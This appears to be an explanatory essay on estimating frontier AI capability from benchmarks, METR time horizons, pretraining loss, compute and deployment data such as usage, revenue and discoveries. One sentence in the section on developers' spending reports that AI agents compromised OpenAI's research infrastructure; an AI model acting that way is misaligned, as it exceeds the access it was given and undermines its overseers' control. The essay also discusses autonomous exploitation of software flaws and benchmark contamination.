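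Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of 60 text benchmarks, and more often in older ones. They compared the best score on each benchmark, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$\text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

An index near 1 means that sampling noise could explain the whole gap. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers based the standard error on the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. If the top scores on such a test were 95% and 92%, the index would be 0.86 (classed as high), but counting all 400 questions would lower it to 0.05 (low). When the researchers used the full count on their data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the ranking hardly changed. The study is therefore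 better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

The index can also be high when the top models have all stalled at a similar low score, such as 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation*. A stagnant benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

### The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so saturation appears as a wider interval around the estimate instead of a cluster of scores near 100%. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the following month. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the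 upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the model's attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. The upper end depends on the long tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 failed few of them, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so some samples contained little evidence of where its success rate would fall to 50%. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration in those months could have been a statistical artefact.

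The upper end of the interval is twelve times the lower end. At a doubling every four months, which was METR's estimate of the pace before November, that is more than 14 months of progress. The choice of curve adds uncertainty, since reasonable alternatives gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revised her forecast despite the imprecision of this evidence. In January, before joining METR, she had expected the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. In March she raised her estimate to over 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She also cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a C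 compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

How much the measurement alone justified this depends on the pace of progress. The table shows what the horizon would be after ten more months.

| Horizon in February | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 hours | 68 hours | 35 hours |
| 66 hours | 373 hours | 192 hours |

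All but one of these figures exceed 24 hours, so raising the forecast was reasonable, but they are not enough to tell whether 100 hours was the right new value. By November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person a working week, a length between Cotra's two forecasts, although METR had changed its task suite by then.

The next large model was beyond the suite's range. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The estimate is a *censored* observation, which makes values well below 16 hours unlikely but gives little information about values above. Entering it as an ordinary figure of 16 hours would pull the nowcast down. The standard Kalman filter can't use it correctly, because the filter requires a number with symmetric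 noise.

### Faulty answers, leaked answers and targeted training

Some benchmarks have a ceiling below 100%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge released in 2020. Lee reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, the leading models since 2024 have scored between 88% and 93%, and developers have stopped reporting MMLU results.

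If a modeller assumes that a benchmark's ceiling is 100%, errors in the answer key will make models look less capable than they are. A model whose capability is 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5% on a test with a slope of 0.21, but if 7% of the answer key is wrong, it will score about 92%. A curve that ignored these errors would place the model only 11 points above the difficulty, with a standard error of 3.4. The estimate would be nearly 9 points too low and look fairly precise. Faulty tasks matter even more for measures of high reliability. If 2% of tasks were impossible, no model could have a 99% time horizon, and METR gives sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not reporting that measure.

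*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. It can raise the model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. A score of 98% on MMLU would be evidence of contamination, because the model would have to reproduce mistakes in the answer key.

METR checked for contamination by recalculating its horizons without the 34 tasks whose solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

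Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at tasks that involve optimising a program. Removing the public tasks from the estimate cannot settle whether METR is right, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public and removing them also removes the type of task the model is best at.

A developer can also train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark without using any of its questions. The model would then do better on new questions of the same type too, but its score becomes a worse guide to its ability on other kinds of task. This may be why Epoch AI found acceleration in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have explicitly targeted, but not on WeirdML, whose format has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning.

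Saturation makes an estimate less precise, and a modeller can account for that with the right noise formula. Errors in a benchmark's answer key bias the estimate downwards, while contamination and targeted training bias it upwards, and none of these widens the stated interval. Targeted training weakens the third premise most because it changes how a benchmark relates to general capability, and outsiders seldom know when that has happened.

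### Joining successive benchmarks

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually write a harder one. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, helped create Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. According to Lee, the top score rose from 13.4% at the exam's release to 44.7% by April 2026. An index can link old and new benchmarks through models tested on both, such as GPT-4o mini in the ECI example. This extends the index's range, but each link adds error.

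The size of the error depends on the scores that the shared models get. Suppose that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1:

| Scores of the shared models (old test, new test) | Error in the join with one model | Error with five models | Error after four such joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 3.4 ECI points | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 95%, 5% | 6.2 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

For one shared model, the error in the difference between the two difficulties is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Averaging over five models divides this error by the square root of five. Independent errors in successive joins partly cancel, so the total error after four joins is twice the error of one join instead of four times. In the lower row, the total reaches 5.5 points, which is about one doubling of the time horizon at the rate that held when Epoch AI launched the ECI.

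Errors with a common cause add up instead of cancelling. If contamination of the older test made every join overstate the new test's difficulty by 2 points, the total error after four joins would be 8 points. The two versions of METR's time horizon may have a similar problem. If the next version stretched the scale by as much as Costa estimated for the last change, a doubling on the original version would become a 2.7-fold increase on the next one. METR attributed the differences between its two versions mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software.

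Errors in the joins between benchmarks affect how far today's models appear to be above those of 2023, and therefore the long-run rate of progress that a nowcast would use to fill gaps. They don't affect comparisons between two current models that were tested on the same benchmarks.

Economists also have to join series. When the US Census Bureau changed the industry classification behind its retail sales figures in 2001, it recalculated the new series back to 1992, giving users about nine years of overlap for estimating how the two series were related. The old series still measured retail sales well throughout those years. But evaluators replace a benchmark because it has stopped measuring the best models, so the overlap often consists of models that score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one, where both are least precise. They can run old models on the new test,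 but if those models all score about 1%, the results add little information about how the two tests are related.

### The remedies and their costs

METR's most direct remedy is to write longer tasks. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At METR's usual rate of about four attempts per task, 20 such tasks would cost at least $640,000, and METR would also need to find enough experienced programmers willing to spend four weeks on each. The cost rises in proportion to task length, so if time horizons double every 3.6 months, timing tasks long enough to match them will cost ten times as much after a year.

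A contributor to the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that researchers spent several years of combined work on the still incomplete set of human completion times. They expect longer tasks to be harder to build and less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained. Enlarging the suite may also help only briefly. METR did so at the end of January 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the new version as nearly saturated.

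Expert estimates of task length are much cheaper than timings, but METR found that only about 80% of them were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are also likely to include many whose times are too high, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to be in that group. METR's rough correction for this lowers the time horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

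Longer tasks may not be harder. Cotra suggests that many month-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks that a team of AI agents could divide up. If so, models that could do 80-hour tasks might also manage much larger projects, and longer tasks would add to the cost of the suite without extending its range. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team of people would need.

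Another option is a task with no maximum score, such as making a program run as fast as possible. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. One task can show that a new model is better at that kind of work, but it cannot replace a broad suite. METR's pilot on how much different models speed up human researchers also avoids a ceiling, but it requires hours of paid human work for each model.

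Unsolved problems in mathematics or science have no published answers that could leak into training data. But until a model solves one, all models score zero, which gives no more information about their relative ability than if all had perfect scores. Nobody knows in advance how hard the problem is or how long a person would need to solve it, so a solution is difficult to place on a scale. Each problem can also be used only once, because later models can learn the published solution.

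Keeping a test unpublished protects it against contamination, but models can still saturate it by learning to do the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were no more resistant to saturation than public ones, though only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. They also found that benchmarks written by experts lasted longer, but this comparison did not fully adjust for the benchmarks' ages. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answers for mistakes, and it means METR can test open-weight models only through services that do not store its tasks.

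Introducing each new test earlier, while the best models still score about 80% on the old one, would improve a nowcast most. In the example above, this nearly halves the error in the join without more tasks or models. Evaluators would have to pay for the new test before they needed it and run both tests for as long as the scores overlapped.

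## Training compute and pretraining loss as signals

Tests hard enough for the best models are expensive, so a modeller might instead estimate capability from what goes into a model. Training compute has no maximum, and a developer knows a model's training compute and pretraining loss before outsiders test the finished model. However, neither measures capability, and how each relates to capability changes over time.

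### How outsiders estimate training compute

The calculation is simple if the developer discloses the model's size and the amount of text in its training. Text enters a model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and training a standard model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. For models that use only a fraction of their weights on each token, only that fraction counts toward the total.

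If the developer keeps those figures secret, outsiders can work from the hardware:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips average in practice, counting the time they spend waiting for data and for one another. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, perform about $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

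Errors in the inputs to a training compute estimate multiply. If an outsider knows the number of chips and the length of the run to within a factor of 1.5 each, and utilisation to within a factor of 1.3, the estimate is good to within a factor of about 1.9 when the errors are independent. It could be off by a factor of 2.9 if all the errors are in the same direction.

Outsiders often don't know how many chips a company used to train a model. They can instead estimate the company's total capacity, either by dividing a data centre's power supply by the power each chip needs or by taking a chip maker's sales and guessing how many chips went to each buyer. The company divides that capacity between training, experiments and serving customers. If a new model could have taken anywhere from 5% to 30% of a year's capacity, that uncertainty alone gives a sixfold range for its training compute. Anthropic's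 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, which would narrow this range.

Developers now disclose less about most closed models. OpenAI published the size and training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. Costa's record has no compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026.

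### What a unit of compute buys

Even an exact compute figure would mislead, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. The benchmark-linking method behind the ECI estimates capability without using compute, so researchers can use it to measure how much less compute later models needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues did this and found faster efficiency gains than earlier studies had, though their results were broadly consistent with those studies.

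A newer experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), separates the gains due to better data from those due to better training recipes. Patel and Han took one public recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, or about 1.9-fold a year.

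At that rate, a model trained today gets 3.5 times as much out of each operation as one trained two years ago. If the true rate were threefold a year, it would get nine times as much. Patel and Han used at most $10^{19}$ operations to train a model, about 30 million times fewer than the 90-day run in the example above, and they warn that careful data selection may help large models less. They also argue that better recipes matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that cannot be measured on small models.

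Companies also differ in pretraining efficiency at any given time. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the AI developer has made pretraining more than ten times as efficient, judged by its models' loss on private code. By the same test, Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient as the open-weight model Kimi K2. Magic benefits from reporting a large gain, but even a gain of a few times would be as large as the error in a good compute estimate. A nowcast that assumed average efficiency would underestimate the company with the best methods, which may well be the one at the frontier.

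### Measuring pretraining loss

Pretraining loss reflects both the amount of compute and how well the developer used it. To calculate it, the developer gives the model a text that was not in its training data and records the probability $p_i$ that the model assigned to each token before seeing it. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI publishes this loss as log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

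Loss cannot fall to zero, because even an ideal model could not foresee every name or comment that a programmer chooses. The usual description is

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $E$ is the part that no model could remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for a given training method. Each tenfold increase in compute then reduces the loss by less than the one before, so a loss that falls faster and faster points to much faster growth in compute, better methods, or both. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the two.

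Nobody knows $E$, so it is hard to say how large a given improvement is. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 removes almost half of the avoidable error if $E$ is 0.6, but less than a quarter if $E$ is 0.3.

### The series from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures help competitors but considers the need for shared safety measures across the industry more urgent. Pachocki also argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from training to predict text. If so, loss should be one of the best available indicators of capability.

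*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Most of the fall in loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

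*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a 2026 METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, fits two joined straight lines to the loss data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio depends on how one fits the trend and that METR gives a range of roughly four to ten.

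Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it as a response to Pachocki. Each company measures loss on its own code, so one company's lower loss may only mean that its code is more repetitive. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that only the slopes are comparable. Comparing slopes still requires care, because a fall of 0.1 is a larger achievement on text where little of the loss is avoidable.

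Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the difference between the two companies comes from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The sevenfold figure therefore partly reflects how slowly OpenAI's pretraining had been improving, and nowcasters should not apply it to the whole industry.

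### A break in loss but not in the indexes

If loss were a close guide to capability, the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, should have sped up sharply in early 2026 as well. METR finds no matching break in either. Kaplan's examples show how far loss and capability can diverge:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
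| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

oaoage labels these scores AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1 on its own ECI, so the choice of index makes little difference here. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly moved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining and so cannot affect the loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

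The table also gives a rough estimate of how much a lower loss alone raises the score. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasoned at length before answering, but GPT-4.5 was larger. Its loss was 0.028 lower and its score 10 points higher, a gain of about 3.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. At that rate, eight months of METR's faster trend, from February to October 2026, should have added about 37 points to OpenAI's best score.

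The actual gain was between 10 and 13 points. Epoch AI put GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, at 156.2. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart put it at 169. In the ten months before February, OpenAI's best score had risen by about 9 points. Progress on the index was somewhat faster after the break in loss, but nowhere near seven times as fast. One pair of models is a weak basis for a conversion rate, but the gap is too wide to be explained by rounding.

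### Possible explanations

Megan Kinniment and two METR colleagues proposed an explanation in a 5 December research note described by Techkoll. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before the answer. A model that improves at this can score much higher with almost no change in loss. Both the ECI and the MCI let models use output flexibly. OpenAI's balance between better prediction and better use of output may have shifted over the years.

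Suppose OpenAI's index score rose by 15 points every year, with 3 points coming from better prediction and 12 from better use of output before 2026, and the reverse afterwards. The loss would suddenly start falling much faster, even though the index kept rising at the same rate. The earlier history fits this account. When capabilities began improving faster in 2024, Epoch AI found that developers had started using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and longer reasoning within the same few months, while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat.

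The explanation is weak because it requires a coincidence, in which one source of progress slowed by about as much as the other sped up. That would be less surprising if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but there is no public evidence on how it divided them. METR calls the explanation a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports. Evaluators could test the hypothesis by limiting old and new models to the same small amount of output. If it is right, scores under that limit should have started rising faster in early 2026.

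*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the loss fell so suddenly because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as the result of two years of research arriving at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. In gw's account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, then used computing power it had already accumulated to train larger models in quick succession. gw presents this as the leading explanation, not as established fact.

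It would also explain why the break is clearer at OpenAI than at Anthropic, whose pretraining loss had kept falling. But it does not explain why the indexes failed to follow, so METR's hypothesis could also be true.

How to extend the series in a nowcast depends on what caused the break. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to late 2026, when it reached 0.76. If a backlog caused the steeper fall, the loss should return to roughly that average pace once the backlog runs out, and would fall by about 0.01 in the next three months. If the new pace lasts, the loss would fall by 0.04 in the same three months.

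The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement produced the curve's shape, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. Sampling error is probably not the main danger, because all 13 models predict the same text. An unusually difficult sample would raise every model's loss, and the effect would largely cancel out in comparisons between models.

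Changes in the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, are harder to dismiss. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as before would have about 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, which would mean that models improved during the years when the chart is flat. Correcting for this would make the early trend steeper and the break smaller. Reporting loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

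The training data could matter more. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the things developers adjust to improve pretraining. If OpenAI added much more code in 2026, its models would predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at everything else. Patel and Han declined to compare their own models by loss because the models had learned from different collections of text. OpenAI's chart makes that kind of comparison across four years. If the company published losses on other kinds of text and they showed no break, that would suggest the training mix caused the break in the code losses.

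### How much weight each input deserves

Kaplan's examples give a rough estimate of how noisy loss is as an indicator of capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and their scores of 130, 133 and 140 have a standard deviation of about 5. The table applies the Kalman filter's formula to both standard deviations.

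| What the nowcast already knows | Standard deviation before the loss figure | Weight if noise is 5 points | Weight if noise is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results for the model | 2 points | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Only the trend of earlier models | 6 points | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Pretraining loss adds little information once a model has benchmark results. It could be valuable for an internal model that nobody outside the company has tested, such as the one in OpenAI's series. Kaplan chose these examples to show the limits of loss, so the noise may be smaller in general. But the calculation assumes that the modeller knows the average relation between loss and capability. The modeller would have to estimate that relation separately for each company, using 13 models at OpenAI and Anthropic's own series.

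The errors are also correlated within a company. If a company is strong at reinforcement learning, its models will consistently do better than expected from their loss, so more loss figures from that company will not average the error away. A modeller could reduce this error by adding an indicator of how much reinforcement learning each model had or how much it gains from longer output. Without such an indicator, a steep fall in loss should raise the upper end of the nowcast's interval more than its central estimate.

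Training compute deserves almost no weight as a direct measurement of today's closed models, because the estimates are missing and the efficiency of each company's methods is unknown. It is more useful for open-weight models, whose size anyone can check. For closed models, compute fits better in the transition equation, which predicts how much capability will change before the next test results arrive. If a company opened a data centre that tripled its capacity, a modeller could expect faster progress over the following months and allow a wider range of outcomes, without assuming that any particular model was already better.

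## Use, revenue and effects in the world as signals

Deployment data come from what people do with a model after its release, whereas training compute and pretraining loss date from before it. Deployment data are closer than test scores to what most people care about, but they also depend on many things besides capability.

| Series | Who publishes it | How soon | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
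| Frequency of use | Pollsters, statistical agencies | Weeks to ten months | Awareness, free access, question wording |
| Revenue | AI companies, when they choose | Weeks to months | Prices, sales effort, competition |
| Price of a given performance | Research groups | After benchmark results | Cheaper chips, competition |
| Developers' own use of agents | AI companies | Weeks | List prices, spare computing power |
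| Code written and accepted | AI companies, evaluators | Weeks to months | Choice of tasks, standards of review |
| Discoveries | Researchers | Days to years | Effort, secrecy |
| Disclosed software flaws | Public databases | Daily, with later revisions | Effort spent searching |
| Cyber incidents | Pollsters, security companies | Weeks to years | Defences, attackers' motives |
| Employment | Statistical agencies | Days after the month ends | Business cycle, interest rates |

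### How many people use AI, and how often

Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. If each poll had about 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on this 11-point rise is about 2 points, so chance cannot explain it.

The level of daily use is much less certain. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) gives 24% for February, about three times the March figure from Ipsos (2026). The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the gap. Ipsos asked AI users on how many days they had used AI in the last week, and 16% of them, or about 8% of all adults, said six or seven. Pew asked how often people use chatbots in general, and someone who skips weekends might still answer "daily".

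A constant bias would matter little, because a nowcast could use the change and ignore the level. However, the questions have changed too. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a survey of 2,015 adults on 9–11 October, the first in a monthly series. Its highest answer option is now "5 or more days", so nobody can extend the six-day series.

Other polls run more often or report much later. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) uses twice-monthly surveys and puts weekly use at 65% of adults in May, up from 52% three months earlier. The Census Bureau collected data on household AI use in June 2025 and released them ten months later, in April 2026. Time horizons grow about sevenfold over a delay of that length, at METR's latest estimate of the pace.

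Even a prompt and accurate usage figure would be weak evidence of what frontier models can do. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that the most common use in the Census data was searching for information. Someone who uses AI mainly for that gains little from a model that can also do a week of programming. Daily use could also double because people had formed a habit, even if the models had not changed.

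### Revenue, prices and developers' own spending

Payment is better evidence of value than use is, because customers can stop paying. Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue (the recent rate scaled up to a year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese companies together earned about $11 billion from AI.

These figures are a poor guide to relative capability. The best Anthropic and OpenAI models had the same ECI that month, although Anthropic's revenue was about 60% higher. The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the closed models in cybersecurity, a much smaller gap than in revenue. Customers may all prefer the slightly better product, and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

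Falling prices also distort revenue as a signal. Stewart reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. If a service's price fell that far in a year and customers bought ten times as much of it, the seller's revenue would drop by 23%.

A modeller could use the price series to correct revenue, but should not add it to the nowcast as a separate indicator of capability. Researchers need benchmark scores to decide which models perform equally well, so any benchmark error would enter the nowcast twice. Prices could also keep falling after the best models had stopped improving.

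A developer's spending on its own agents is more informative about the frontier, because staff can use models that the public cannot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

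According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the median was about $150 a day in June, stayed near that level into July, then climbed steeply to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the median rose in response to a new model before outsiders could test it.

The rise could have other causes. A switch to a model with a higher list price would raise the figure even if researchers gave agents no more work. OpenAI had also restricted reinforcement learning from 20 July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and reports that researchers found other uses for the freed computing power. It does not say how much of that computing power went to coding agents.

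Measuring use by how long agents run avoids the price problem. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday, up from less than one before June. But this measure counts eight hours spent on a failed task the same as eight hours spent on a successful one.

### Code written and code accepted

The share of work done with AI can saturate, as a benchmark can. OpenAI reports that Codex, its coding agent, produces 99.8% of the output tokens that AI generates within the company each week. That share can hardly rise further, even if the next model is much better.

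The amount of code has no such ceiling, but it overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 analysis in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa examines Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day into their projects' main code as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make an individual researcher somewhat more than twice as productive. A simple example shows why the two numbers differ. If a researcher spends half the day on code and becomes eight times as fast at it, the same day's work gets done only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

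An AI agent's code can pass a benchmark's tests without being good enough for a project to accept. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, a model tries to fix a reported problem in an open-source project, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. In March 2026, METR found that the projects' maintainers would not merge about half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents had written. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% would produce useful fixes for only about 40% of the tasks. METR limits this conclusion to agents that get no additional help or human feedback, whereas a person whose first attempt is rejected can usually revise it.

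A changing discount would distort a nowcast, whereas the loading would absorb a steady discount of one half. Suppose an older model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those fixes, while a newer model passes on 80% and maintainers would accept 40% of those. The benchmark score rises by 20 points, but the share of tasks with an acceptable fix rises only from 30% to 32%. Repeating the review with each generation of models would reveal such a change, though it takes maintainers' time.

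OpenAI has something close to a continuous version of this check. It uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. However, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate will understate progress if they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit an agent.

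### Whether discoveries have sped up

Counts of discoveries measure AI's effects on public knowledge, whether it worked alone or helped a person. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compares progress before and after January 2026 in three fields. Disclosures of software flaws had accelerated sharply and progress in mathematics somewhat, but progress in algorithms showed no clear change. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

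In mathematics, the data series published with little delay are the hardest to interpret. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers does not show how many contain important results.

Lists of open problems are a better test of importance, but the numbers are small. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 problems. People solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the following eight months, solvers settled two more and half of another, and AI was involved in one of the two and in the half. Even if the half counts as a whole, three or more results in eight months would occur by chance about one time in eight at the old rate.

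Solutions to the most famous problems are even rarer. Mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems between 2000 and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is strong evidence that AI can now do mathematics of that difficulty, but one event cannot establish a rate of progress.

METR collected seven data series on progress in algorithms. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI has made five of the recorded contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the total improvement. METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling because a January 2026 paper reported new records on five optimisation problems using a simple model and very little computing power.

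METR suggests four explanations for the differences between fields: people may have spent more on AI searches for software flaws, some problems may suit AI better than others, companies may keep their best algorithms secret, or the data may be worse in some fields. Secrecy would be a particular problem for a nowcast, because the missing discoveries would be those closest to the internal frontier. Whatever the explanation, a modeller cannot extract one common factor from three fields that respond so differently.

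### More software flaws but no more incidents

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Epoch AI (2026) counts the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, report to a public database. These organisations reported about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with at most about 490 in any month before the announcement. Yet Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of US adults experiencing a cyber incident.

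Tests provide the clearest evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build a working attack, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. This suggests that the model was unusually capable, subject to the usual problems with benchmarks.

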